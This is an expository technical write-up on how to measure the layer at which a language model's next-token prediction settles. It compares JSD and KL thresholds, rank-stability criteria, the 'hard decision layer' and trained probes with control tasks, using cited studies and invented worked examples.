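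When the final distribution puts nearly everything on one token, a threshold g of 0.25 bits requires a layer to give that token 58%, while 0.75 bits requires only about 10%. The ratio predicted accuracy better when "settled" meant that the final token had some probability than when it meant that the token had most of it. If that holds on other models, the useful signal is how late the eventual prediction starts to emerge, and it has little to do with when the distribution stops changing.

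### Changing the distance measure

For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level, Chen and colleagues also replaced JSD with KL(p ‖ q) and with one minus the cosine similarity between the intermediate and final hidden states. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Distance measure | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine | 0.633 | 0.172 |

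The JSD figures differ slightly from the 0.862 and 0.941 in the paper's main results for the same model and settings. A gap of 0.05 suggests some noise in the procedure, but too little to explain a change from 0.869 to −0.698.

Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence fails because it is asymmetric and numerically unstable. They argue that early layers spread probability over many tokens that later drop to almost zero, which makes the divergence "artificially small". The instability is real, but the argument about size seems to be backwards. In KL(p ‖ q), where p is the final distribution and q is the early layer's, tokens with almost no final probability do contribute almost nothing. However, the probability q assigns to them leaves less for the tokens that p favours, and this makes the divergence large. If q is uniform over V tokens, KL(p ‖ q) equals log V minus the entropy of p,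 which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 200,000 and a final entropy of 1 bit.

A simpler explanation is that they changed the strictness of the criterion along with the measure. They applied "the same configurations" to all three, which presumably includes the threshold of 0.5. That threshold is much harder to meet for KL divergence, for a reason that holds for any two distributions. The average m is the single distribution with the lowest mean divergence from p and q. Using q in place of m can therefore only increase that mean, and since KL(q ‖ q) is 0,

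JSD(p, q) ≤ ½ KL(p ‖ q)

A KL divergence of at most 0.5 implies a JSD of at most 0.25 in the same unit. The KL version is therefore at least as strict as JSD with g = 0.25, the setting that had already weakened the relationship in the threshold sweep, so it classifies at least as many tokens as deep in every response. If it classifies nearly all tokens as deep, the differences between responses become small and depend on the few tokens that settle early.

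The comparison shows that the correlation depends heavily on the combination of measure and threshold. Because a threshold of 0.5 means something different for JSD, KL divergence and cosine similarity, a fair test would choose a separate threshold for each so that all of them label the same share of tokens as deep. KL divergence might still do worse in that test, but until someone runs it, we can't conclude that JSD is the better measure.

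### Higher reasoning levels, lower ratios

One result seems to contradict the interpretation of the ratio as effort. When Chen and colleagues compared the three reasoning levels of GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, higher levels had better accuracy but lower ratios, even though responses with a higher ratio tend to be more accurate within a given level.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a higher level moves computation from depth to length, so each token needs less revision but the model writes many more of them. They also point out that a longer response has a larger denominator, but the ratio falls only if the additional tokens settle earlier than the rest. That could easily happen, since long reasoning often repeats numbers and phrases already in the text. They accept that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between modes of the same model, so a model with a ratio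 of 20% doesn't necessarily think harder than one with 10%.

### The same threshold on other models

No one seems to have independently replicated the correlation with accuracy yet, although *Think Deep, Not Just Long* is an ICML 2026 paper. The closest study is *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), which uses the measure for another purpose. It applies the measure to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B), with tasks in grade-school mathematics, Python programming, Boolean logic and common sense.

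They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the depth fraction of 0.85 but changed the definition to require JSD to stay below the threshold at every later layer, so it measures when the distribution settles permanently. They also apply the final normalisation before decoding. Between 46% and 76% of the tokens counted as deep, compared with under 20% in the two examples from Chen and colleagues.

Several differences could contribute to this gap. Requiring settling to last can only raise the share. The models and tasks also differ. Yauw and colleagues computed JSD with SciPy but didn't specify whether they squared the output. If they didn't square it, their threshold was 0.36 bits instead of 0.5, which would raise the share further. It is also unclear where their deep range begins. They list cutoffs at layers 23, 40 and 27, each one layer lower than Chen and colleagues' rule gives, so they either rounded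 down or numbered the layers from zero.

Yauw and colleagues call the threshold "architecture-specific" in their method section, but they used 0.5 for all three models. A different threshold for each architecture would make sense, because typical JSD values differ between architectures. They acknowledge that, with a shared threshold, the shares of deep tokens are not directly comparable across models. They did adjust a setting of the study's other measure by architecture. That measure picks out tokens whose final hidden state is unusually closely related to the correct answer.

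Between 63% and 94% of these answer-related tokens were also deep, depending on the model and task. Yauw and colleagues conclude that tokens that matter for the answer also need a lot of computation. But about half to three quarters of all tokens are deep, so some of this overlap would occur by chance. The lowest figure, 63% for Llama-8B on code, is within the range expected for tokens picked at random.

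The deep tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' example, in which function words often settled early. Common tokens will top any list of raw counts, so the list doesn't prove that they settle later than other tokens. To show that, Yauw and colleagues would have to report the fraction of each token's occurrences that are deep. Still, if most commas count as deep thinking, the label is misleading for these models, however well the ratio predicts accuracy.

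## When does the order of the candidates stop changing?

KL divergence and JSD both need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. A researcher can avoid this threshold by sorting the vocabulary by probability at each layer and comparing only the order. *Rank stability* means that the order of the leading candidates no longer changes from layer to layer. The researcher still has to decide which tokens to follow and whether their exact order matters.

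### Definitions of rank stability

Let R_ℓ(v) be the rank of token v after layer ℓ, with 1 for the most probable, and let w be the final top token. A loose criterion follows only w and requires

R_ℓ(w) ≤ m

A looser test than top-1 agreement checks whether a layer's top m tokens include the model's final top token; the two are the same when m = 1. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses m = 3 on two models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 40% of samples matched in the middle layers, and the share rose towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, no sample matched before layer 19. These are match rates at single layers, so they don't measure how many predictions had settled.

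Other criteria follow the k leading tokens. Let T_ℓ be the set of the k most probable tokens after layer ℓ. The top-k overlap with the final layer L is

overlap_ℓ = |T_ℓ ∩ T_L| / k

If 8 of the 10 leading tokens at a layer are also among the final 10, the overlap is 0.8. The Jaccard index for the same data is 8/12, or 0.67, because it divides by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. The top-k set has settled once the overlap reaches 1 and stays there. The strictest version of this criterion also requires the k tokens to be in their final order. With k = 1, the overlap reduces to top-1 agreement, which *From Words to Amino Acids* reports for protein models.

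Here is an invented eight-layer model whose final candidates are "river", "lake" and "sea". Before layer 4, "river" is outside the top three.

| After layer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the | river | sea |
| 5 | river | the | sea |
| 6 | river | sea | lake |
| 7 | river | sea | lake |
| 8 | river | lake | sea |

The eventual winner is in the top three from layer 4 and leads from layer 5. The top-3 set settles at layer 6, but its order doesn't settle until layer 8. The order can never settle before the set or the winner does. The set can settle before the winner if two of its members are still swapping first place.

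All of these criteria use a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Researchers who study multiple-choice questions often rank only the tokens for the answer options, such as A, B, C and D.

### Do the candidates settle in order of rank?

Lioubashevski and colleagues define the k-th saturation layer as the first layer from which the k-th ranked token stays the same through the final layer. In their illustration from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" ranks first from layer 44 onward, "ball" ranks second from layer 45 and "ribbon" ranks third from layer 46.

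They used the logit lens to test whether this order is typical in GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens of news text. They ran the same test on a 24-layer image classifier (ViT-L/16, with 5,000 images) and on the 32-layer decoder of the speech recogniser Whisper-large (5,000 recordings). At each position they ranked the saturation layers of the first five places from earliest to latest, then averaged each place's rank across positions. In GPT-2 and the image classifier, the average rank rose with every place from first to fifth. In Whisper it rose only from first to third.

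To test this against chance, they used a strict version of Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of places that settle in the expected order, and D is the number that settle in the reverse order or at the same layer. The saturation layers at each position were shuffled 1,000 times, and the real average was higher than every shuffled average in all three models.

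So the ordering is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it is weak. The average τ for GPT-2 was 0.187, which Lioubashevski and colleagues call moderate agreement. This means about 59% of pairs settled in the expected order, and the rest were tied or reversed. The share was about 57% for the image classifier and 60% for Whisper. Chance is somewhat below 50%, because ties count against the ordering in the shuffled data too. On average, the first token settles before the second and the second before the third, but this order is a poor guide to what happens at any single position.

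Part of the ordering also comes from the method. The 85% filter limits how late first place can settle but doesn't limit the other places. This makes first place tend to settle before the rest even if the places settle independently, and shuffling doesn't remove the bias. (The "toy" example fails the filter, since layer 44 is beyond the cut-off.) But the filter can't explain why second place tends to settle before third.

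Another part of this is simple arithmetic. If the last change in first place is a swap between the top two candidates, second place changes in the same layer, so it can't have settled earlier. Second place can settle before first only if, in a single layer, the eventual winner rises from below the runner-up to first place and the old leader drops from first place to below the runner-up.

The gaps between candidates also matter. If a model's logits were independent draws from a bell curve, the average gap between second and third place would be about half the gap between first and second, and the gap between third and fourth would be about a third of that first gap. Layer updates of equal size would then keep reshuffling the lower places long after they had stopped changing the top one. This would explain why Lioubashevski and colleagues also found this order of settling, up to fourth place,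 in a GPT-2 with random weights. Its τ was 0.082, so training seems to strengthen the effect, but some of it occurs without training.

### The task-transition explanation

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model determines the top token, then the runner-up, and so on, as a series of separate tasks, and that it switches from one task to the next at each saturation layer.

The first is a classifier that predicts the current task from a single hidden state. It was right 91.4% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 20% by chance, even though the training data was balanced so that the layer number couldn't reveal the task. But the same method also reached 86.1% on an untrained GPT-2, which has random weights and hasn't learned any task (chance was 33.3% because there were only three tasks). The classifier may therefore be detecting something more basic, such as how far ahead the leading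 token is. States from neighbouring layers of the same position, which are very similar and usually have the same label, may also have ended up in both the training and the test data. The paper describes an ordinary five-fold split and doesn't mention keeping such states in the same fold.

The second piece of evidence is an intervention by Lioubashevski and colleagues. They took pairs of nearby positions with the same final prediction but saturation layers at least 10 apart, such as the two "artist" predictions that settle at layers 25 and 40. They copied a hidden state from the early-settling position into the next layer at the late-settling one. If the copied state came from the saturation layer or later, the top token usually settled at the layer where they inserted it. If it came from an earlier layer, this almost never happened.

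The experiment would probably give the same result without any task switch. A state from the saturation layer or later already has "artist" in first place, so inserting it at a position where "artist" will win anyway should put "artist" in the lead immediately. A better test would insert a state in which a different token has settled and check whether the model starts to settle its runner-up.

The order in which places settle may still be useful. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, the second candidate was the correct next word 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17.1% of the time if it had settled only in the last layer. Some of that difference may come from easier text, where candidates settle earlier and guesses are more often correct.

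There is little evidence on newer language models. Hu proposes that the distribution first concentrates on a few candidates, then the top token settles, and then the runners-up do. But Hu measured only the first two steps and took the third from Lioubashevski and colleagues. The data to check the third step should already exist, since Hu saved the 256 leading tokens at every layer for all six models. Wei and colleagues saw constant changes among the ten leading tokens of gpt-oss-20B, which fits the idea that lower places settle late but doesn't show that the places settle one after another.

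### The Hard Decision Layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes the stronger claim that each model settles on an answer at a fixed layer. The study tests four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Every question has four options, and the prompt ends just before the answer letter. At that position, the study uses the logit lens to rank the four letters after each layer, then averages the rank of the letter that ends up first. The hard decision layer is the layer where this average rank falls the most.

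The clearest case is Qwen3-4B on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts. At layer 25 of 36, the average rank of the model's eventual answer fell from 2.31 to 1.04, and accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.70, close to the final 0.72. With 100 questions, an average of 1.04 and the reported standard deviation of 0.20 imply that the eventual answer ranked first in 96 questions and second in the other four. This is good evidence that Qwen's ranking settles at one layer.

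The definition doesn't guarantee this, however. Every curve has a steepest step, so every model has a hard decision layer, whether or not the ranking stays put afterwards. Suppose 40% of questions settle at layer 18 and the other 60% are spread evenly over the 12 layers that follow. The steepest drop is at layer 18, but most questions settle later. (The printed formula also has the wrong sign. It selects the layer with the largest *increase* in average rank, while the text and the reported layers refer to the largest decrease.)

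A better indication of commitment is how much of the distance to first place the eventual answer covers at that layer. If its average rank is 2.5 just before and 1.75 at the layer, it has covered half the distance to 1. The reported ranks give these shares:

| Model | QASC | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 44% | 66% | 48% |
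| Mistral-7B | 63% | 68% | 63% | 54% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 60% | 42% | 50% | 34% |

Qwen is the only model in which nearly all of the reordering happens in one step. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, the average rank of the eventual answer after the step is still 1.97, with a standard deviation of 1.05. These figures imply that the eventual answer was not yet first among the four candidates on between 47 and 61 of the 100 questions, so it is hard to call the step a decision.

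The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 0.25 before the hard decision layer, 0.45 after it and 0.59 at the final layer. The 0.45 is an average over all layers from the hard decision layer onwards according to one caption, but the accuracy at that layer alone according to another, for a table that repeats some of the same numbers. If it is an average, it includes the final 0.59, so accuracy at the hard decision layer itself was probably below 0.45. Either way, the study's suggestion that up to 43.75% of Llama's layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy looks too optimistic.

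The study also reports that a model's hard decision layer stays the same across datasets and after fine-tuning. This mostly holds. Qwen's is layer 25 on all four datasets, with three, four or five options, and after fine-tuning. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's moves from layer 18 to layer 23, then returns to 18 after fine-tuning. The steepest step may be noise here, because there were only 100 questions and Llama's final accuracy on them was 0.32, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

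Qwen's accuracy on QASC rises most steeply at layer 25 with either letters or roman numerals as labels, but the labels affect how much it improves afterward. With roman numerals, accuracy is 0.57 after this step and rises to 0.77 in the later layers, a gain of 20 percentage points, compared with 2 when the labels are letters.

### Why four options can settle before the vocabulary does

A ranking of four lettered options depends only on the six pairwise comparisons between the letters, so the other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect it. Suppose the final answer is "B", and that at some intermediate layer "the" has a probability of 0.30, "B" has 0.0004, and the other three letters have 0.0001 each. "B" already leads the options, although hundreds of other tokens may rank above it. If "B" stays ahead of the other letters in every later layer, the choice among the options has settled, even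 though stopping at this layer would produce "the".

In a multiple-choice question with four lettered options, a letter that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among the options. So if the final top token is one of the options, the leading option settles no later than the top token of the whole vocabulary, and often earlier. Ranking only the options is suitable for finding out when one of them begins to lead, but it is the wrong criterion for early exit unless the system also restricts its output to the options.

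The chance level also differs. With four options, a random ranking puts the eventual answer first 25% of the time, so 40% agreement at some layer is much less impressive for four letters than for the full vocabulary.

In a small test on free-form text, *The Hard Decision Layer* tracks Qwen's ten leading tokens at output positions 10, 50, 100 and 200 as the model solves grade-school mathematics problems. The top token became stable around layer 25, but the others showed no clear pattern. The paper takes this as a hint that the layer matters beyond multiple choice, but it could also be another case of the top token settling before the lower ranks.

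For multiple-choice questions, the hard-decision study ranks the option letters but doesn't count other forms of the same answer, such as "b" or "second", so an option can be ahead in a form that the ranking leaves out. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering in two stages, with the model first settling on an option and then connecting it to the symbol it has to output. A probe on the hidden states at line breaks in the prompt identified the chosen option perfectly from layer 12 in Llama-3.2-3B and from layer 20 in Qwen3-8B. The hard-decision study used different models, so the layer numbers aren't directly comparable. But if the two-stage account is right, a sudden jump in the ranking of the letters may mark the point where the model attaches a letter to an answer it has already chosen.

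## When can a trained probe recover the answer?

The logit lens can miss an answer that the hidden state holds in a form the output step can't yet use. For example, the state may represent the chosen option but not its letter. A trained probe can find the answer earlier because it learns from examples how to read each layer. But the result then depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

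### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. At layer ℓ the probe computes

f_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Trained probes resemble the logit lens, except that each layer has its own matrix W_ℓ and offset b_ℓ. Training adjusts these to predict the correct class of each image and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once.

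In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of 16 blocks. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

The steady fall may seem odd, since a layer can't add information about the image that its input didn't contain. The explanation is that a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the class. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photo of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it in time to run away. (In a transformer, the no-new-information rule applies to all positions together. A single position can gain information from earlier ones through attention.)

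The probes on ResNet-50 also differed in size. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to one number, so the probes had 256 inputs at the earliest blocks and 2,048 at the last ones. Larger probes could explain part of the improvement, but probably not much of it, because the error hardly changed the first two times the number of channels doubled. Transformers don't have this problem, because their hidden states have the same length at every layer.

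### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use probes to date the prediction for a single image. Their probes are k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no weights to train. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their hidden states at the input, at a series of layers and at the final softmax.
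2. Run the image of interest through the network and, at each of these points, find the 30 training images with the most similar states.
3. Let each of the 30 vote for its own class. The class with the most votes is the probe's answer at that layer.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every answer equals the network's final prediction.

That layer is the *prediction depth*. With g_ℓ(x) as the probe's answer for image x after layer ℓ and ŷ(x) as the network's final prediction, it is

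min { ℓ : g_ℓ′(x) = ŷ(x) for every ℓ′ ≥ ℓ }

Prediction depth measures lasting settling with a different readout. Suppose the network classifies a picture of a deer as a horse, and the votes from layer 0 (the input) to layer 5 are deer, deer, horse, deer, horse, horse. The first crossing is at layer 2, but the prediction depth is 4 because the vote returns to deer at layer 3. If the vote at the softmax were still "deer", the formula would give no depth.

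Baldock and colleagues tested the measure on three kinds of network and four image datasets. Images with a low prediction depth tended to be typical examples of their class, and the network was more likely to classify them correctly. Many of those with the highest depths were mislabelled or confusing. Depths correlated between architectures, more strongly between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a plain one.

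Here too, images with a near-tie at the output seem to settle late. In 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the average prediction depth of a test image had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between its two highest logits, on a logarithmic scale.

The depth at which a prediction settles can depend on whether the image was in the training data. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different subsets of CIFAR-10, so each image was sometimes trained on and sometimes held out. For some images, the average depth differed greatly between the two cases. For example, predictions for held-out images of birds flying against a blue background tended to settle early on a wrong class, because the birds look like aeroplanes, but they settled late when the images were in the training data with their true label.

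### True labels and the model's own output

In the deer example, the votes match the true label at layers 0, 1 and 3 but never settle on it. Researchers can compare a probe's answers with the true label or with the model's output, but only the comparison with the output shows at which layer the model's prediction settled. They also have to choose which of the two to train the probe on. Baldock and colleagues take the votes from the labels of the training images but compare the result with the network's prediction. The tuned lens is in effect a probe that uses the model's output for both training and comparison.

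A probe's result can depend greatly on what it is trained to predict. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 2,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate prompt, the model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Kumaran took the hidden state just after the model first answered, before it had seen the second prompt, and trained two linear probes at every layer. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain.

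The study scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kumaran repeated the test on Gemma 4 31B:

| Model | Probe for the later decision | Probe for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95, at layer 32 | 0.64, at layer 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.94, at layer 38 | about 0.66, from layer 30 |

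A probe can predict what the model will do from its hidden state much better than it can predict whether the model is right. This makes sense because correctness depends on facts that the model may not know, and a probe can't recover those from the hidden state. A researcher who required an AUROC of 0.9 would find a layer where the probe predicts the model's decision, but no layer where it predicts correctness.

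The probe results don't show that Gemma 3 decides at layer 32 and evaluates its answer at layer 35. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe levels off before the decision probe peaks, which is the reverse order. The location of a peak on a nearly flat curve is also mostly noise. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.64 is about 0.01, which could easily exceed the difference between neighbouring layers.

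The "decision" here is the model's response to a later prompt, not a next-token prediction, and it depends on how that prompt is worded. Kumaran's standard version warned the model to be careful, and a neutral version generally led to less abstention. At layer 32, the model can't have decided how to respond to wording it hasn't seen. The probe more likely detects a readiness to stand by the answer, which becomes a decision when the model reads the later prompt.

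### Accuracy by layer and the date of one prediction

The accuracy curves of Alain and Bengio and of Kumaran summarize whole sets of examples, so they don't show when any single prediction settled. If a probe is right about 70 of 100 examples at both layer 10 and layer 20, these may be the same 70. But the two sets could share as few as 40 examples, in which case 30 answers went from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right. The accuracy curve would be flat even though 60 of the 100 answers had changed.

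If a probe matches the model's choice on every example at layer 12 and at all later layers, then every prediction has settled by layer 12 under that probe. The perfect identification of the chosen option in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* is therefore more informative than a high average would be. But it gives only the latest layer at which the predictions could have settled, and many may have settled earlier.

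In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. Probes in the earlier layers tended to assign mislabelled images to their original classes, while those in later layers increasingly gave the random labels that the network had memorised. An average over all the training images would obscure this shift by including the ordinary images, for which no such shift would be expected.

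### How the probe and the accuracy bar move the date

A more powerful probe can reach a given accuracy at an earlier layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. They also tested an untrained network that received the same word vectors as ELMo.

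On the untrained network, a linear probe predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, and a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.1%. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe reached 97.2%. If the bar were 97%, the linear probe would first pass it at ELMo's first layer, but the neural probe would already pass it on the untrained network, which had learned nothing about context.

Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. Such a probe could compute the answer from the embeddings if it received the states at all positions, and every prediction would then count as settled at layer 0.

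The amount of training data has a similar effect. Hewitt and Liang reduced theirs from 39,832 sentences to about 4,000 and then 400. Probes for parts of speech still did well with less data. But probes for a harder task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, became much less accurate. A small training set can therefore make difficult information appear at a later layer, or not at all, even if the hidden states are the same. (The number of neighbours is less of a worry, as Baldock and colleagues found that the accuracy of their probes hardly depended on it.)

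The accuracy bar matters as well, because probe accuracy often rises gradually. The final probe on ResNet-50 was right about 69% of the images. Using the error rates from Alain and Bengio, the first block to reach a given share of that accuracy is:

| Share of the last probe's accuracy | First block to reach it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 16 |

Depending on the accuracy threshold, the same measurements could support a claim that the class is available two thirds of the way through the network or only at the end. Prediction depth needs no accuracy threshold because it compares one answer with another, but it still depends on the probe.

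### Control tasks

A probe may answer correctly because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn that "walk" is usually a verb. It could then label the word correctly just by recognising it, without any information about its role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure this. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

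On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. The neural probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags very little.

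Selectivity can also change which layer looks best:

| Linear probe | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because words are easier to recognise there.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a check on probe accuracy, but these tasks have known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is relatively trivial. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in the training data. This is relevant to prediction depth because a nearest-neighbour probe also has no learned parameters but stores the whole training set.

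*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the language model with one that had random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it tested. So control accuracy, which measures how well a probe can memorise, depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. I would be wary of comparing two layers on selectivity alone, because making words easy to recognise is enough to lower a layer's selectivity.

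To apply a control task to next-token predictions, a researcher could assign a random class to each *current* token and check how well the probe learns these classes at every layer. But a benchmark question usually appears only once. If every question had its own random answer, control accuracy on held-out questions would stay at chance however powerful the probe was. The random labels would have to depend on something that recurs, such as the subject of the question.

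### When a middle layer beats the last one

Probe accuracy doesn't always peak at the last layer. Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, divided each of two image classifiers, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, into five stages. They removed the top stages one at a time and predicted the true CIFAR-10 class from the remaining stages. Their probe fits a small non-linear regression to the 100 training images with the nearest hidden states. Accuracy was usually highest with one or two of the top stages removed, and the drop at the last layer was larger in the transformer than in VGG-19.

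Mercier and Santin suggest that the top layers specialise too much in the original training objective. That is plausible, but they don't say which data the networks were pretrained on. If it was a different set of images, the last layer would be adapted to other classes, and a drop there would be unsurprising. The curves for the full training set also come from a single run. The effect may depend on the type of probe too, since Alain and Bengio's linear probes did best at the last layer of ResNet-50.

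Mercier and Santin didn't measure how often their probes agreed with the networks' own predictions, but accuracy alone puts a limit on it. If a probe is right on 80% of images and the network on 75%, the probe must be right on at least 5% where the network is wrong. In general,

agreement with the output ≤ 1 − |probe accuracy − model accuracy|

If a probe on a middle layer is more accurate than the full model, it must disagree with the model's output on some inputs. The correct answer is easiest to extract at the layer with the best probe accuracy, which may come well before the layer where the model's own prediction settles.

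In an extreme case found by Baldock and colleagues, the probe at layer 4 was right on 98% of 100 selected CIFAR-10 images and the full network on only 25%. The two must have disagreed on at least 73 of the images. The images were selected for most strongly combining a late prediction depth when held out of the training data with an early one when included in it. Such images tend to start near their true class and end up in another, so the selection favours the early probe, and the result doesn't mean that stopping at layer 4 would generally improve the network.

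### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information the probe can use to predict the answer. It doesn't show that later layers use this information. For example, Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network itself. Its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so the probe could identify nearly every digit even though the network's own output was presumably close to a guess.

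A probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the answer. Kumaran also trained the decision probe for Gemma 4 on the last token of the question, before the model had seen the options, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.68. The model had not yet chosen an answer to stand by, so the probe was probably detecting features of the question, such as how obscure it was.

A probe's failure to recover the answer is also ambiguous. On the grammatical-dependency task, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% and a neural one 93.9%, which suggests that some of the information was present in a form the simple probe couldn't recover. However, the neural probe's selectivity was only 1.9 points, so memorisation may explain part of the gap. If a linear probe first recovers the answer at a late layer, the delay may therefore reflect the limits of the probe.

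To test whether the model uses the information a probe recovers, a researcher has to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. Kumaran did this only in Gemma 4, using directions derived from the model's confidence rather than from the decision probe. The interventions changed how often the model abstained, which is evidence that confidence-related states influence the decision. The AUROC of 0.95 at layer 32 of Gemma 3 is still only correlational evidence.

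## How far apart can the criteria date the same prediction?

Even when two researchers use the same readout, their criteria can put the settling layer of one token at opposite ends of the model. Take an invented six-layer model with a vocabulary of four tokens, and suppose the readout gives these distributions at one position:

| After layer | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | JSD (bits) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
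| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.718 | 0.242 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.607 | 0.158 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 6 (final) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KL column is KL(p ‖ q), where p is the final distribution and q is the layer's. TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one into the other. At layer 2, 0.15 has to move from D to A. B and C already have their final values, so KL has only two non-zero terms and equals 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.35) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.178 − 0.069 = 0.109.

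The final top token is A, with a margin of 0.20 over B. The criteria date this prediction as follows:

| Criterion | Settling layer |
|---|---|
| JSD at most 0.5 bits, first or lasting | 1 |
| Top-1 agreement, first crossing | 2 |
| KL at most 0.1 nats, first crossing | 3 |
| Top-1 agreement, lasting | 4 |
| KL at most 0.1 nats, lasting | 5 |
| Full order of the tokens, first or lasting | 5 |
| KL at most 0.02 nats, first or lasting | 6 |

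Each of the six layers is the settling layer under at least one criterion.

### Where the differences come from

At layer 1, the tokens are in the reverse of their final order, with A last, but JSD is only 0.24 bits. The prediction therefore counts as settled at the threshold of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used for the deep-thinking ratio, and even at 0.25, the lowest value they tried (assuming they measured in bits). The tiny vocabulary exaggerates the problem, because two spread-out distributions over only four tokens have to overlap, whereas they don't have to in a real model with a much larger vocabulary.

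Layer 2 has the right top token but fails the 0.1-nat KL threshold, while layer 3 has the wrong top token and passes. Both layers give A too little probability. At layer 2 the missing probability is on D, while at layer 3 most of it is on B, the final runner-up. KL divergence weights each token by its final probability, so extra probability on B offsets more of the loss from A than extra probability on D does. TV measures only how much probability is in the wrong place, and by that measure layer 2 is closer to the final prediction.

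A is the top prediction from layer 4 onwards. But at layer 4, A's probability is 0.90 instead of its final 0.50, and C ranks above B, unlike in the final order, so neither the distribution nor the order has settled.

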